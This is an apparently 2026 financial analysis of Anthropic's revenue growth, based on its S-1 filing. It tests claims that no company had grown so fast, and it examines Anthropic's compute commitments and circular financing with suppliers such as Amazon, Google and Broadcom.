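Usage revenue is the number of tokens sold multiplied by their average price. Anthropic's reported figures don't include the number of tokens, but the cost of serving them is a rough guide. Kahn reports that this cost was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% on a year earlier, while revenue rose 1,300%. The serving cost per dollar of revenue fell from about 88 cents to 15 cents.

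Two extreme cases would produce that result. If the average price per token stayed the same, Anthropic sold 14 times as many tokens and served each one for about a sixth of the old cost. If the cost per token stayed the same, it sold 2.35 times as many tokens at about six times the old price.

The truth is probably much closer to the first case. In November 2025, Anthropic cut the list price of its Opus models by two thirds. The average price could still have risen if customers moved from cheaper models to Opus, but hardly sixfold. OpenRouter's figures also suggest that volume rose. Use of Opus 4.6 there about doubled between early February and late March, roughly in line with Anthropic's revenue. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of Claude's use, and its figures don't show what large companies paid after discounts.

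The price of a token also differs from the price of a finished task. According to Rijo, the S-1 states that Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer that switches has to run about 1.7 times as many tasks to spend the same amount, so cheaper tasks raise revenue only if customers find enough new work for the model.

### Why spending jumped

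One explanation is that the models improved. Fortune credited Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity with attracting new business customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and treats demand as depending on how good Claude is relative to its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he links slower growth in the third quarter to a "rough patch" in which users disliked several Claude models and OpenAI released a strong one. The slowdown fits his view, but he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, which would have the same effect.

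Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 came out in February, after the run rate had climbed from $9 billion to about $13 billion, so they can't explain that rise. Opus 4.5, which came out in late November with the price cut, is a better candidate for the growth in January. Because the better model and the lower price arrived together, the revenue figures don't show how much each contributed.

Agents could explain such a fast rise. A chatbot answers a question once, while Claude Code plans a change, writes it, runs tests and fixes what fails, sending text to the model at each step. If each step costs 75 cents, as in the earlier Opus example, a 20-step job costs $15 before any discount for repeated text. A developer who starts ten such jobs a day, 230 days a year, would spend $34,500, and an employer with 29 such developers would be a million-dollar customer. At the average of $75 a month for office users,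 the employer would need more than 1,100 people to spend as much.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how revenue could multiply without many new users. Better models and heavier token use also seem to be parts of the same explanation. An agent that makes a serious mistake at the fifth step isn't worth running for twenty, so a modest improvement in reliability can justify much longer jobs, which use more tokens. This is the most convincing account of the jump, but proving it would require data on tokens per task that Anthropic hasn't published.

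Sceptics put more weight on trial budgets and waste, such as the reported half-billion-dollar bill. The run rate would include such spending just as it includes spending on useful work. Trials and waste are unlikely to explain most of the increase, because sales were spread across thousands of customers and revenue more than doubled again in the following quarter. But companies can experiment for more than three months, and nobody outside Anthropic's customers knows what share of the April spending paid for work they had decided to keep doing.

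## Testing the claim that no company had grown so fast

Jim VandeHei's claim holds only for companies already selling more than $10 billion a year. Neither company filings nor a search by Epoch AI shows one that grew as fast as Anthropic after reaching that size. The broader claim that no company of any size had ever grown so fast is false. Two vaccine makers grew faster in 2021, and Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, has added far more dollars of revenue in the same amount of time.

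### What VandeHei claimed

In his Axios column of April 13, 2026, VandeHei wrote that he could find no company that had "scaled organic revenue this quickly at this level". Organic revenue growth comes from a company's own sales, not from buying other companies. He had looked in technology, oil and wartime manufacturing, but he didn't explain how he searched or name any wartime manufacturer. Willison (2026) repeated the claim in late May, when Anthropic's run rate had risen from $30 billion to $47 billion.

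VandeHei discussed five companies, of which OpenAI was the closest match. The video-call company Zoom roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic, but from a much smaller base. Snowflake, which sells data software, took a decade to reach its first $1 billion. Standard Oil took 34 years to build its near-monopoly and bought many of its competitors, so its growth wasn't organic. The fifth, Google, is the easiest to check because its accounts are public.

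### Making the comparison fair

Google's revenue rose from about $0.4 billion in 2002 to $6.1 billion in 2005, and VandeHei wrote that Anthropic had covered "nearly four times more ground" in one quarter. His arithmetic is right, since Anthropic's run rate had risen by $21 billion and Google's revenue by $5.7 billion, but he compared a run rate with a year's revenue.

Anthropic's filed revenue was $4.6 billion in the twelve months to December 2025 and $8.9 billion in the twelve months to March 2026. This twelve-month total grew by $4.4 billion in one quarter, about 75% of what Google gained in three years. In 2024 prices, Google's gain was about $9 billion, roughly twice Anthropic's, but Anthropic was still growing much faster because its gain took only three months.

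Adjusting for inflation changes the companies' sizes more than their growth rates. Google's revenue grew 14-fold from 2002 to 2005 before the adjustment and about 13-fold after it.

The two companies account for revenue similarly, counting it before subtracting payments to partners. Google counted the full price of ads it placed on other websites, although it passed most of that money on to the sites. Payments to partners were 31% of its advertising revenue at the end of 2006 (Bryant, 2007, *Google 4Q 2006*). Subtracting these payments would have reduced Google's revenue by far more than the roughly 8% reduction for Anthropic, so comparing net revenue would make Anthropic's lead larger.

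### From $1 billion to $10 billion

The table shows each company's last year with revenue under $1 billion and its first year above $10 billion, without adjusting for inflation. Google's figures come from its *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2006*, and BioNTech's come from its 2021 results (BioNTech, 2022). Newsweek quotes Moderna's figures from the company's earnings report. OpenAI's 2022 revenue is a reported figure, and its 2025 revenue is what the company expected.

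| Company | Last year under $1 billion | First year over $10 billion | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 2020: $0.80 billion | 2021: $18.5 billion | 1 |
| BioNTech | 2020: €0.48 billion | 2021: €19.0 billion | 1 |
| Anthropic | 2024: $0.39 billion | 2026: $33.2 billion by September | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2022: $0.03 billion | 2025: about $13 billion | 3 |
| Google | 2002: $0.44 billion | 2006: $10.6 billion | 4 |

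The nine-month figure for Anthropic is from the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). By that figure, Anthropic passed both $10 billion and $30 billion in the same calendar year.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* adds two companies whose annual revenue went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Uber, from 2014 to 2017, and the natural gas exporter Cheniere Energy, from 2015 to 2018. It also lists Google at three years instead of four, probably because its figures are in 2024 dollars. Google's 2005 revenue of $6.1 billion is about $9.9 billion at 2024 prices.

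For a company growing this quickly, revenue over the previous twelve months gives more precise dates than calendar-year revenue. By this measure, Anthropic passed $1 billion around May 2025 and $10 billion in mid-April 2026, about when VandeHei's column appeared. It passed $30 billion around the start of September. These dates are estimates from the quarterly accounts, but an error of a few weeks would not change the comparison with Google or OpenAI.

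OpenAI and Anthropic can also be compared by run rate. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's run rate passed $1 billion in 2023, was roughly $6 billion at the end of 2024 and topped $20 billion in 2025. It reached about $30 billion in the late spring of 2026. OpenAI therefore took roughly three years to grow from $1 billion to $30 billion, compared with 15 months for Anthropic.

### The vaccine makers

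Moderna's revenue grew 23-fold in 2021, and BioNTech's grew 39-fold to about $22 billion, after both began selling COVID-19 vaccines at the end of 2020. Anthropic's twelve-month revenue was about $0.7 billion in March 2025, close to Moderna's 2020 revenue, and it grew 12- or 13-fold over the next year, roughly half as much as Moderna's.

Anthropic does better on quarterly figures. The next table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Moderna's figures are from *Moderna skyrockets on Street-beating Q4 driven by COVID-19 vaccine sales* (Whooley, 2022).

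| Company and quarter | A year earlier | Revenue | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNTech, October–December 2021 | €0.35 billion | €5.5 billion | 16.0 |
| Moderna, October–December 2021 | $0.57 billion | $7.2 billion | 12.6 |
| Anthropic, January–March 2026 | $0.38 billion | $4.7 billion | 12.6 |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | $0.79 billion | $11.6 billion | 14.7 |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $1.38 billion | $17.0 billion | 12.3 |

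In the quarter before VandeHei's column, Anthropic grew exactly as fast as Moderna had, but from a smaller base. Two quarters later it was growing at nearly the same rate from a base more than twice as large as Moderna's.

VandeHei might not accept the vaccine makers as counterexamples. He wrote that many of America's biggest companies had grown through acquisitions or government contracts, while Anthropic had "customers lining up to buy". Governments were the main buyers of COVID-19 vaccines. BioNTech's agreements with the European Commission alone covered up to 2.4 billion doses through 2023. But sales to governments normally count as organic revenue, so excluding them adds a condition that is not in his main sentence. It would also be inconsistent to exclude the vaccine makers on the grounds that the pandemic created their market, since VandeHei included Zoom, which also benefited from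 the pandemic.

BioNTech's growth to €19 billion in revenue also remains a valid example, because BioNTech used a stricter measure than Anthropic does. Its partner Pfizer sold the vaccine in most countries, and BioNTech counted only its share of the profit on those sales, which was €14.4 billion, about three quarters of its revenue. Anthropic's figure includes the cloud platforms' fees.

The claim that no company had grown so fast would be false if it were about products instead of whole companies. Pfizer's own Covid-19 vaccine sales were $36.8 billion in 2021, the vaccine's first full year, according to Statista. Anthropic's revenue was about $35.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, in its fourth year of commercial sales.

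### Growing from $10 billion upward

Neither Moderna nor BioNTech had reached $30 billion in revenue in a year, and BioNTech reported that its revenue fell to €17.3 billion in 2022. They therefore don't help answer the harder question of how fast a company can grow once it is already large.

Epoch AI searched for US companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a single year from above $10 billion in 2024 prices. It found three:

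- **Nvidia** did so in two consecutive years, starting from about $28 billion.
- **Gilead Sciences** grew from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug.
- **Cheniere Energy** grew from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022, when natural gas prices jumped.

Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere leveled off and then fell over the next two years. Anthropic's twelve-month revenue doubled in about eleven weeks, from $10 billion in mid-April 2026 to $20 billion in early July.

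Epoch AI also measured how long large companies took to grow from about $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue. The last column below estimates how long they took to get from $10 billion to $30 billion, assuming steady growth, where tripling takes 48% as long as growing tenfold. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic use their reported revenue instead.

| Company | $10 billion to $100 billion | $10 billion to $30 billion |
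|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | 5 years | 2.4 years |
| Meta, formerly Facebook | 7 years | 3.3 years |
| Amazon | 8 years | 3.8 years |
| Google | 10 years | 4.8 years |
| OpenAI | not yet | about 1 year |
| Anthropic | not yet | under 5 months |

The entry for OpenAI assumes that the company sells at least as much in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third. It had $22.4 billion in revenue in the first nine months, so another $10 billion would bring the year to over $32 billion.

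Even if the steady-rate estimates are off by a year, Anthropic was several times faster. Google's 2006 annual report describes the usual pattern, in which growth rates decline because they are hard to maintain as revenue increases. Google's revenue grew by a factor of 3.3 in 2003, 2.2 in 2004, 1.9 in 2005 and 1.7 in 2006.

Nvidia grew faster than Anthropic in dollar terms. The company reported that its data-center revenue rose 142% to $115.2 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, an increase of about $68 billion. That is almost twice Anthropic's total revenue for the twelve months to September 2026.

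Nvidia was also adding more revenue in dollar terms than Anthropic in the months when Anthropic's growth made headlines. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter to late January 2026, and its revenue rose to about $81.5 billion in the next quarter. That increase of more than $13 billion was about five times what Anthropic added between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported data-center revenue of $89 billion for the quarter to July, up 117% from a year earlier. That was an increase of $48 billion, compared with $10.8 billion for Anthropic from April to June.

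In percentage terms, Anthropic clearly grew faster. Nvidia's data-center revenue slightly more than doubled in a year, while Anthropic's revenue grew almost 15-fold. A company with quarterly sales of $41 billion can add $48 billion to them without growing unusually fast for this boom, but a company starting from less than $1 billion a quarter couldn't be expected to add that much.

### Which wordings hold

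| Wording | Does it hold? | Deciding comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No company has ever grown so fast | No | BioNTech and Moderna in 2021 |
| No company has added so much revenue so quickly | No | Nvidia |
| No product has reached $30 billion a year so quickly | No | Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine |
| No company has gone from $1 billion to $30 billion a year so quickly | Yes, among known cases | OpenAI, which is taking about three years |
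| No company with over $10 billion a year has grown at this rate | Yes, among known cases | Nvidia, Gilead and Cheniere, which took most of a year to double |

VandeHei's wording, "this quickly at this level", is closest to the last of these. The evidence for it was less clear when he wrote it than it later became. Anthropic's revenue grew 2.3-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from a pace of about $8 billion a year. Moderna's revenue also more than doubled in one quarter in 2021, from a pace of over $7 billion a year. So on the accounts up to March, the two companies are nearly tied, unless government contracts are excluded.

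Anthropic's growth moved clearly ahead of the other companies' in the second quarter, when its revenue grew by a factor of 2.4 from an annual pace of $19 billion. VandeHei's claim was therefore better supported in July than in April. The April run rate already suggested the claim was true, but it was based on only four weeks of sales.

The qualifier "among known cases" matters because Epoch AI concentrated on US companies over the past fifty years and relied largely on asking three AI models for examples, then checking some of them by hand. It invited readers to send in companies it had missed. Its list omits BioNTech, a German company that grew faster than Moderna. Nobody has published a systematic search of older or foreign companies, so "in any era" goes further than the evidence.

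### OpenAI and Anthropic together

Anthropic could have grown quickly by winning business that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Its growth would then reflect a change of market leader more than a new level of demand. You and Bye tested this by adding the two companies' run rates together, since a customer who switches from one to the other leaves the total unchanged.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous date |
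|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.5-fold |

The total grew faster in 2025 than in 2024 and faster still in 2026, when it rose 3.5-fold in less than eight months. Both companies were growing about as fast as any company of their size in history, or faster, according to You and Bye.

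The same method can separate Anthropic's growth in the spring into growth in the companies' combined run rate and growth in Anthropic's share of it. At the end of 2025, the combined run rate was about $30.4 billion, and Anthropic had 30% of it. On April 6 it was about $54.6 billion, and Anthropic had 55%. If Anthropic's share had stayed at 30%, its run rate would have been about $16 billion. The other $14 billion reflects its larger share.

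OpenAI's run rate also rose, by about $3 billion, so Anthropic didn't take that $14 billion out of OpenAI's existing sales. Much of the $14 billion was probably new spending that could have gone to either company, which is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's 3.3-fold growth as the growth of demand for AI. The two companies' combined revenue grew by a factor of about 1.8 over the same 96 days.

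The combined record also holds for actual revenue. The two companies took in about $17.6 billion in 2025 and $55.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times as much. None of the companies that Epoch AI found with more than $10 billion in revenue had tripled it in a year.

Adding companies' revenues together has limits as a historical test, because the same can be done for other industries. Pfizer's and Moderna's Covid vaccines together brought in $54.5 billion in 2021, their first full year on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic took several years to reach that level, but they were still growing quickly when they did, while Pfizer already expected its vaccine sales to fall to $32 billion in 2022.

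The combined total also can't show whether the two companies were taking business from others, such as Google, which sells its own models. You and Bye note that the total mixes Anthropic's gross reporting with OpenAI's partly net figures, but this has only a small effect on growth. Raising OpenAI's run rate by a third in both January and August, to estimate the full price of its platform sales, gives combined growth of about 3.2-fold between those months instead of 3.5-fold.

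You and Bye leave open whether growth will slow. They find it natural to assume that it will as the two companies approach the size of the world's largest firms, but the speed-up in 2026 astonished them. They calculate that if the companies' combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the current world economy in about six years, but they call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast.

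## Following the money to chip and cloud suppliers

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power it uses to train and run its models. Revenue covered the compute bill, which it hadn't done in 2025. But Anthropic has promised suppliers about $900 billion through 2045, and from late 2027 to 2030 the payments will average more per year than its run rate in October 2026.

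### The deal with Google and Broadcom

In its April post, Anthropic described the agreement only as "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom reported to the SEC the same day, in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), that Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom. The figure refers to electrical power, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

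Broadcom helps develop Google's TPUs and supplies them. The business news site Verdict reported that Anthropic can get the new capacity by renting computing from Google Cloud or by using TPUs that Broadcom supplies. When Anthropic raised money in May, its investor GIC published an announcement that put the agreement with Google and Broadcom at five gigawatts. If that is the same agreement, about 1.5 gigawatts will come through Google Cloud.

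Lenders are also part of the Broadcom route, because chips have to be paid for long before they earn back their cost. Augment Pulse, a newsletter, describes a roughly $36 billion deal that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone offered to lenders. A special-purpose company borrows the money, buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The chip supplier is paid up front, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders over several years.

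Broadcom wrote that Anthropic's use of the capacity in the April agreement "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", so Broadcom's shareholders couldn't treat the 3.5 gigawatts as a firm order. Anthropic's terms with Broadcom later became stricter. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports about $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related equipment leases that neither side can cancel except after a default. The size of these leases suggests that they include the capacity announced in April, in which case Anthropic now has to pay for it even if its sales fall.

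Broadcom's shares rose about 3% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026). Broadcom had also announced an agreement to supply Google through 2031, so the rise doesn't show how much investors valued the Anthropic deal. Neither company disclosed financial terms.

Analysts at the bank Mizuho, cited by The Next Web, estimated that Broadcom would get $21 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure equals the total of two orders, for $10 billion and $11 billion, that Broadcom announced in 2025, so the April deal mattered mainly for 2027 and later. The 2027 estimate is larger than Anthropic's $30 billion run rate, but the leases let Anthropic pay for the chips over several years. Spread over five years, $42 billion of chips costs $8.4 billion a year before interest.

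### The other large contracts

The table lists Anthropic's five largest known compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease compute in future years. The figures come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*; Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*; and Almazora. The five-year term of the Broadcom leases comes from *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the S-1.

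| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | $161.2 billion | Five years | $32 billion | After a default |
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | After a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | $37 billion at full capacity | From early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
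| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |

Anthropic owes the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". If it had promised Google $10 billion for a period and used only $7 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $3 billion, subject to some exceptions.

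The Microsoft contract began in November 2025 as part of a deal in which, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitment has since grown by half.

SpaceX is the largest supplier by monthly cost and the easiest to leave. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX's own filing in May showed Anthropic paying it $1.25 billion a month. After further deals, Anthropic expected the bill for data centers running on Nvidia chips to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. That is $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's whole run rate in April. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can give notice, including SpaceX, which develops models that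 compete with Claude.

Anthropic has many smaller suppliers. The chipmaker AMD is to provide more than $20 billion of capacity. Akamai, which runs computing and internet services, has a contract for about $11.6 billion over seven years.

The totals in news reports differ widely because Anthropic kept signing contracts and reporters counted different ones. Reuters' September figure of $518 billion is the sum of six partners' contracts in the confidential draft. By November 2, the public total was $895.4 billion. Larger contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX explain only about $60 billion of the increase. Much of the rest probably comes from a new program called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the program, in which Anthropic leases the computing equipment for dedicated data centers and partners provide the buildings and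 power.

The $895.4 billion in commitments leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Most of that is for additional TPUs that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

### Compute cost per dollar of revenue

Compute took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner, and 48% in the second quarter, according to Rijo. The first-quarter cost follows from those two figures:

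- First half: 55% of $16.286 billion = $8.96 billion.
- Second quarter: 48% of $11.555 billion = $5.55 billion.
- First quarter: $8.96 billion − $5.55 billion = $3.41 billion, or 72% of $4.731 billion in revenue.

The table also includes three other quarters. The figure for late 2025 is based on the ratio of revenue to compute cost in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026).

| Quarter | Compute cost | Cost per dollar of revenue |
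|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| October to December 2025 | $3.0 billion | $1.45 |
| January to March 2026 | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

If compute costs rose in a straight line between the first two quarters of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on compute at the start of April, just before it announced the $30 billion run rate. That would mean roughly 60 cents of each dollar of run-rate revenue went to compute suppliers.

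Compute cost per dollar of revenue fell during the spring because Anthropic had arranged its capacity in advance and then sold far more than before. From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute costs rose by $2.1 billion, or 31 cents per additional dollar of revenue. In the next quarter, that figure rose to 80 cents, partly because Anthropic rented expensive capacity at short notice.

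Most of the compute bill in the first half went to training, research and, to a lesser extent, other work besides serving paying customers. These uses took 40 cents per dollar of revenue, while serving paying customers took about 15 cents. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but that exceeds the whole compute bill for the half-year, so the number probably includes researchers' pay and other research costs.

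The split matters if sales fall. Serving fewer customers uses fewer chips, but Anthropic still owes the same minimum payments, and it can save money on training only if its contracts let it give up the capacity. It could use the idle chips for research, but research brings in no revenue until it leads to something customers will buy.

### Setting $895.4 billion against revenue

Anthropic's commitments are enormous compared with its sales, but the ratio depends heavily on which sales figure a reader chooses.

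| Measure of sales | Amount | $895.4 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate on April 6, 2026 | $30 billion | 30 |
| Filed revenue, 12 months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 25 |
| Run rate on October 31, 2026 | $81 billion | 11 |

The first multiple compares figures seven months apart. Anthropic's sales had grown since the April announcement by the time it signed the Amazon and SpaceX contracts. The October run rate is a fairer match for the November total.

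The multiples compare one year of sales with commitments that last up to two decades, so none of them shows whether Anthropic can pay. A tenant who earns $100,000 a year and signs a ten-year lease at $30,000 a year has promised three times her annual income, but the rent takes only 30% of it each year. Judging Anthropic the same way requires knowing when its payments are due.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from the November 10 amendment, which raised the total slightly. The yearly averages are this report's own calculations.

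| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449 billion | $30 billion |

In the first year, the commitments would take 87 cents of each dollar of revenue if revenue stayed at the October run rate of $81 billion. Anthropic would need $122 billion in revenue, 50% more than that run rate, to bring the share down to the third quarter's compute cost of 58 cents per dollar. The comparison is approximate because some payments may be for equipment whose cost Anthropic will spread over several years in its accounts.

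The commitments for the following three years, at $117 billion a year, will be harder to meet. At 58 cents per dollar of revenue, they would require about $200 billion in annual revenue, nearly seven times the April run rate. That would be modest growth by Anthropic's recent standards, but few companies have ever sold that much in a year. Kahn reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

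Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. About $213.8 billion is for arrangements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as a partner finding the money to build, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion in firm commitments, or 8.4 times the October run rate. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in commitments it couldn't cancel, about six times its run rate at the time. Its firm commitments have therefore grown faster than its sales, even in a year when sales grew ninefold.

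Sean reports that Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus $14.8 billion in unused credit. That would cover the first year's commitments twice, although it has other costs too.

Amodei explained this risk at a conference in December 2025, before the company signed most of these contracts. He said Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Anthropic hasn't published that scenario, so outsiders can't check whether the company could afford $117 billion a year under it.

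### Following $100 through Amazon

Amazon can earn money from a Claude customer in several ways at once. Suppose a bank bought $100 of Claude tokens through Amazon's cloud in the second quarter of 2026.

As the reseller, Amazon collects the bank's $100 and keeps a distribution fee of about $16. Anthropic then spends an average of $48 on compute. Amazon would end up with $64 in total if it supplied all of that compute, or $32 if it supplied a third. The lower figure is more realistic because Anthropic also rents from Amazon's competitors.

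The other $36 goes to salaries, other costs and profit. Amazon benefits from the profit as an investor. It had put $18 billion into Anthropic by the end of June, according to EconoTimes. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from Amazon's accounts that the company valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years.

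Amazon also competes with Anthropic, since it develops its own AI products. If the bank chose an Amazon model instead, Anthropic would get nothing and Amazon wouldn't have to share the sale, but Amazon's stake in Anthropic would lose a little value.

After the fee, Amazon owes Anthropic $84, but it might not pay all of that in cash. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. Zinner explains that when the loans fall due, Amazon can reduce what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements instead of taking repayment in cash. If those agreements include cloud sales, the bank's payment could go toward Anthropic's debt to Amazon.

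Google, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, has the same four roles. It resells Claude, rents computing to Anthropic, owns Anthropic shares and sells its own Gemini models. In March it agreed to buy about $10 billion more shares and to provide up to another $20 billion on request. That money depends partly on Anthropic reaching targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months.

Anthropic warned in the S-1 that these companies could put their own computing needs first, or learn things about its business that would help them compete with it. If they harmed Anthropic, they would lose a large customer and part of their investment. That deterrent is weaker when a cloud company needs scarce chips for its own models.

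### Circular financing or customer demand

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's sales rise by $5 billion even though no money came from outside the two companies.

Anthropic has several arrangements that could work this way. The table compares the money suppliers have invested or offered with what Anthropic has agreed to buy. It leaves out Google's investments before 2026.

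| Supplier | Invested or offered | Anthropic's purchases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $33 billion | $110 billion | 30% |
| Google | $30 billion | $121 billion | 25% |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $15 billion | $45 billion | 33% |
| AMD | $5 billion | $20 billion | 25% |
| Broadcom | $42 billion | $161 billion | 26% |
| Total | $125 billion | $457 billion | 27% |

The similar ratios suggest that suppliers have settled on financing about a quarter to a third of what they sell to Anthropic. This partly supports the circular reading. But even if Anthropic drew all of this financing and spent it with these suppliers, it would still need money from elsewhere to pay for the other 73% of its purchases from them.

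Broadcom has taken on a different kind of risk by guaranteeing another company's debt. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that a company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, and that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. The news site Forkast puts chip-lease debt at $71 billion, which appears to include a second deal of similar size that was still preliminary. Lenders are relying on Broadcom's credit more than on Anthropic's. Broadcom can sell chips now, but it may have to repay some of the debt if Anthropic stops paying rent.

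The circular reading fits Anthropic's early years quite well. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic had $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on compute. Investors had to cover the difference and every other cost. By the end of that year, Anthropic had used up about $10 billion of the roughly $30 billion it had raised, and Amazon alone had put in $8 billion.

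It fits 2026 much less well. In the first quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion and its compute cost $3.4 billion, so its sales were enough to pay its compute suppliers. Tully reports that in the first half of the year, operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. About $3.45 billion remained after equipment purchases, so Anthropic wasn't using new investment to pay for compute.

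Mowshowitz makes a related point, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because $110.8 billion of the money raised came in during the first half of 2026, and Anthropic had hardly had time to spend it. Cash flow from operations is a better test.

Circular financing also inflates a supplier's sales more readily than Anthropic's. Suppliers' money could have raised the $30 billion run rate only if they spent it on Claude. According to Zinner, Google, Amazon and Microsoft do use Anthropic's models themselves or in their products, but how much they pay for them isn't public. Even if Anthropic's five largest customers were all suppliers, the other three quarters of its revenue would have come mostly from other businesses and subscribers.

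The evidence therefore suggests that the April figure came from real customer demand, but it doesn't show whether there will be enough demand for the capacity Anthropic has since ordered. Suppliers and their lenders are relying on Anthropic's promises to build data centers, while most of its own customers can leave at short notice. If sales stop growing, Anthropic will have to pay for unused computing with its reserves or suppliers' credit, which would make the circular reading accurate again.

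### How much suppliers depend on Anthropic

A cloud company's backlog is the value of services that customers have contracted to buy but haven't yet received. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum is about 19% of the $578 billion backlog that Amazon's cloud business reported at the end of September. The true share is probably closer to 18%, because Anthropic had by then used five months of the contract.

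Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, don't name Anthropic in their 2026 filings, so their published backlogs don't show Anthropic's share. Alphabet refers only to "a private company". As another measure, Cape Fear Advisors divides Anthropic's average yearly commitment to each supplier by that supplier's total revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of revenue |
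|---|---|
| Nscale | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Amazon's 1.5% and 19% are both correct. Anthropic's contract is a small part of Amazon's current business because Amazon also has a huge retail business and will deliver the order over ten years. The contract is still a large part of the growth that Amazon's cloud division has lined up.

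The backlog is also less certain than a completed sale. Amazon and Google are guaranteed a minimum payment, but they have to build and power the data centers before they can charge for the computing. Microsoft is more exposed to delays because Anthropic can cancel any part of the contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. Even a guaranteed minimum is only a legal claim, worth the full amount only if Anthropic can pay. If it can't, the suppliers that most need the money would also have the most trouble replacing it.

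The large cloud companies could probably rent much of the capacity to other customers or use it themselves. Nscale, a data-center company whose yearly commitment from Anthropic is about 23 times its own revenue, would have far more trouble doing either. SpaceX could lose a customer worth $37 billion a year on 90 days' notice.

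## Checking whether the pace lasted

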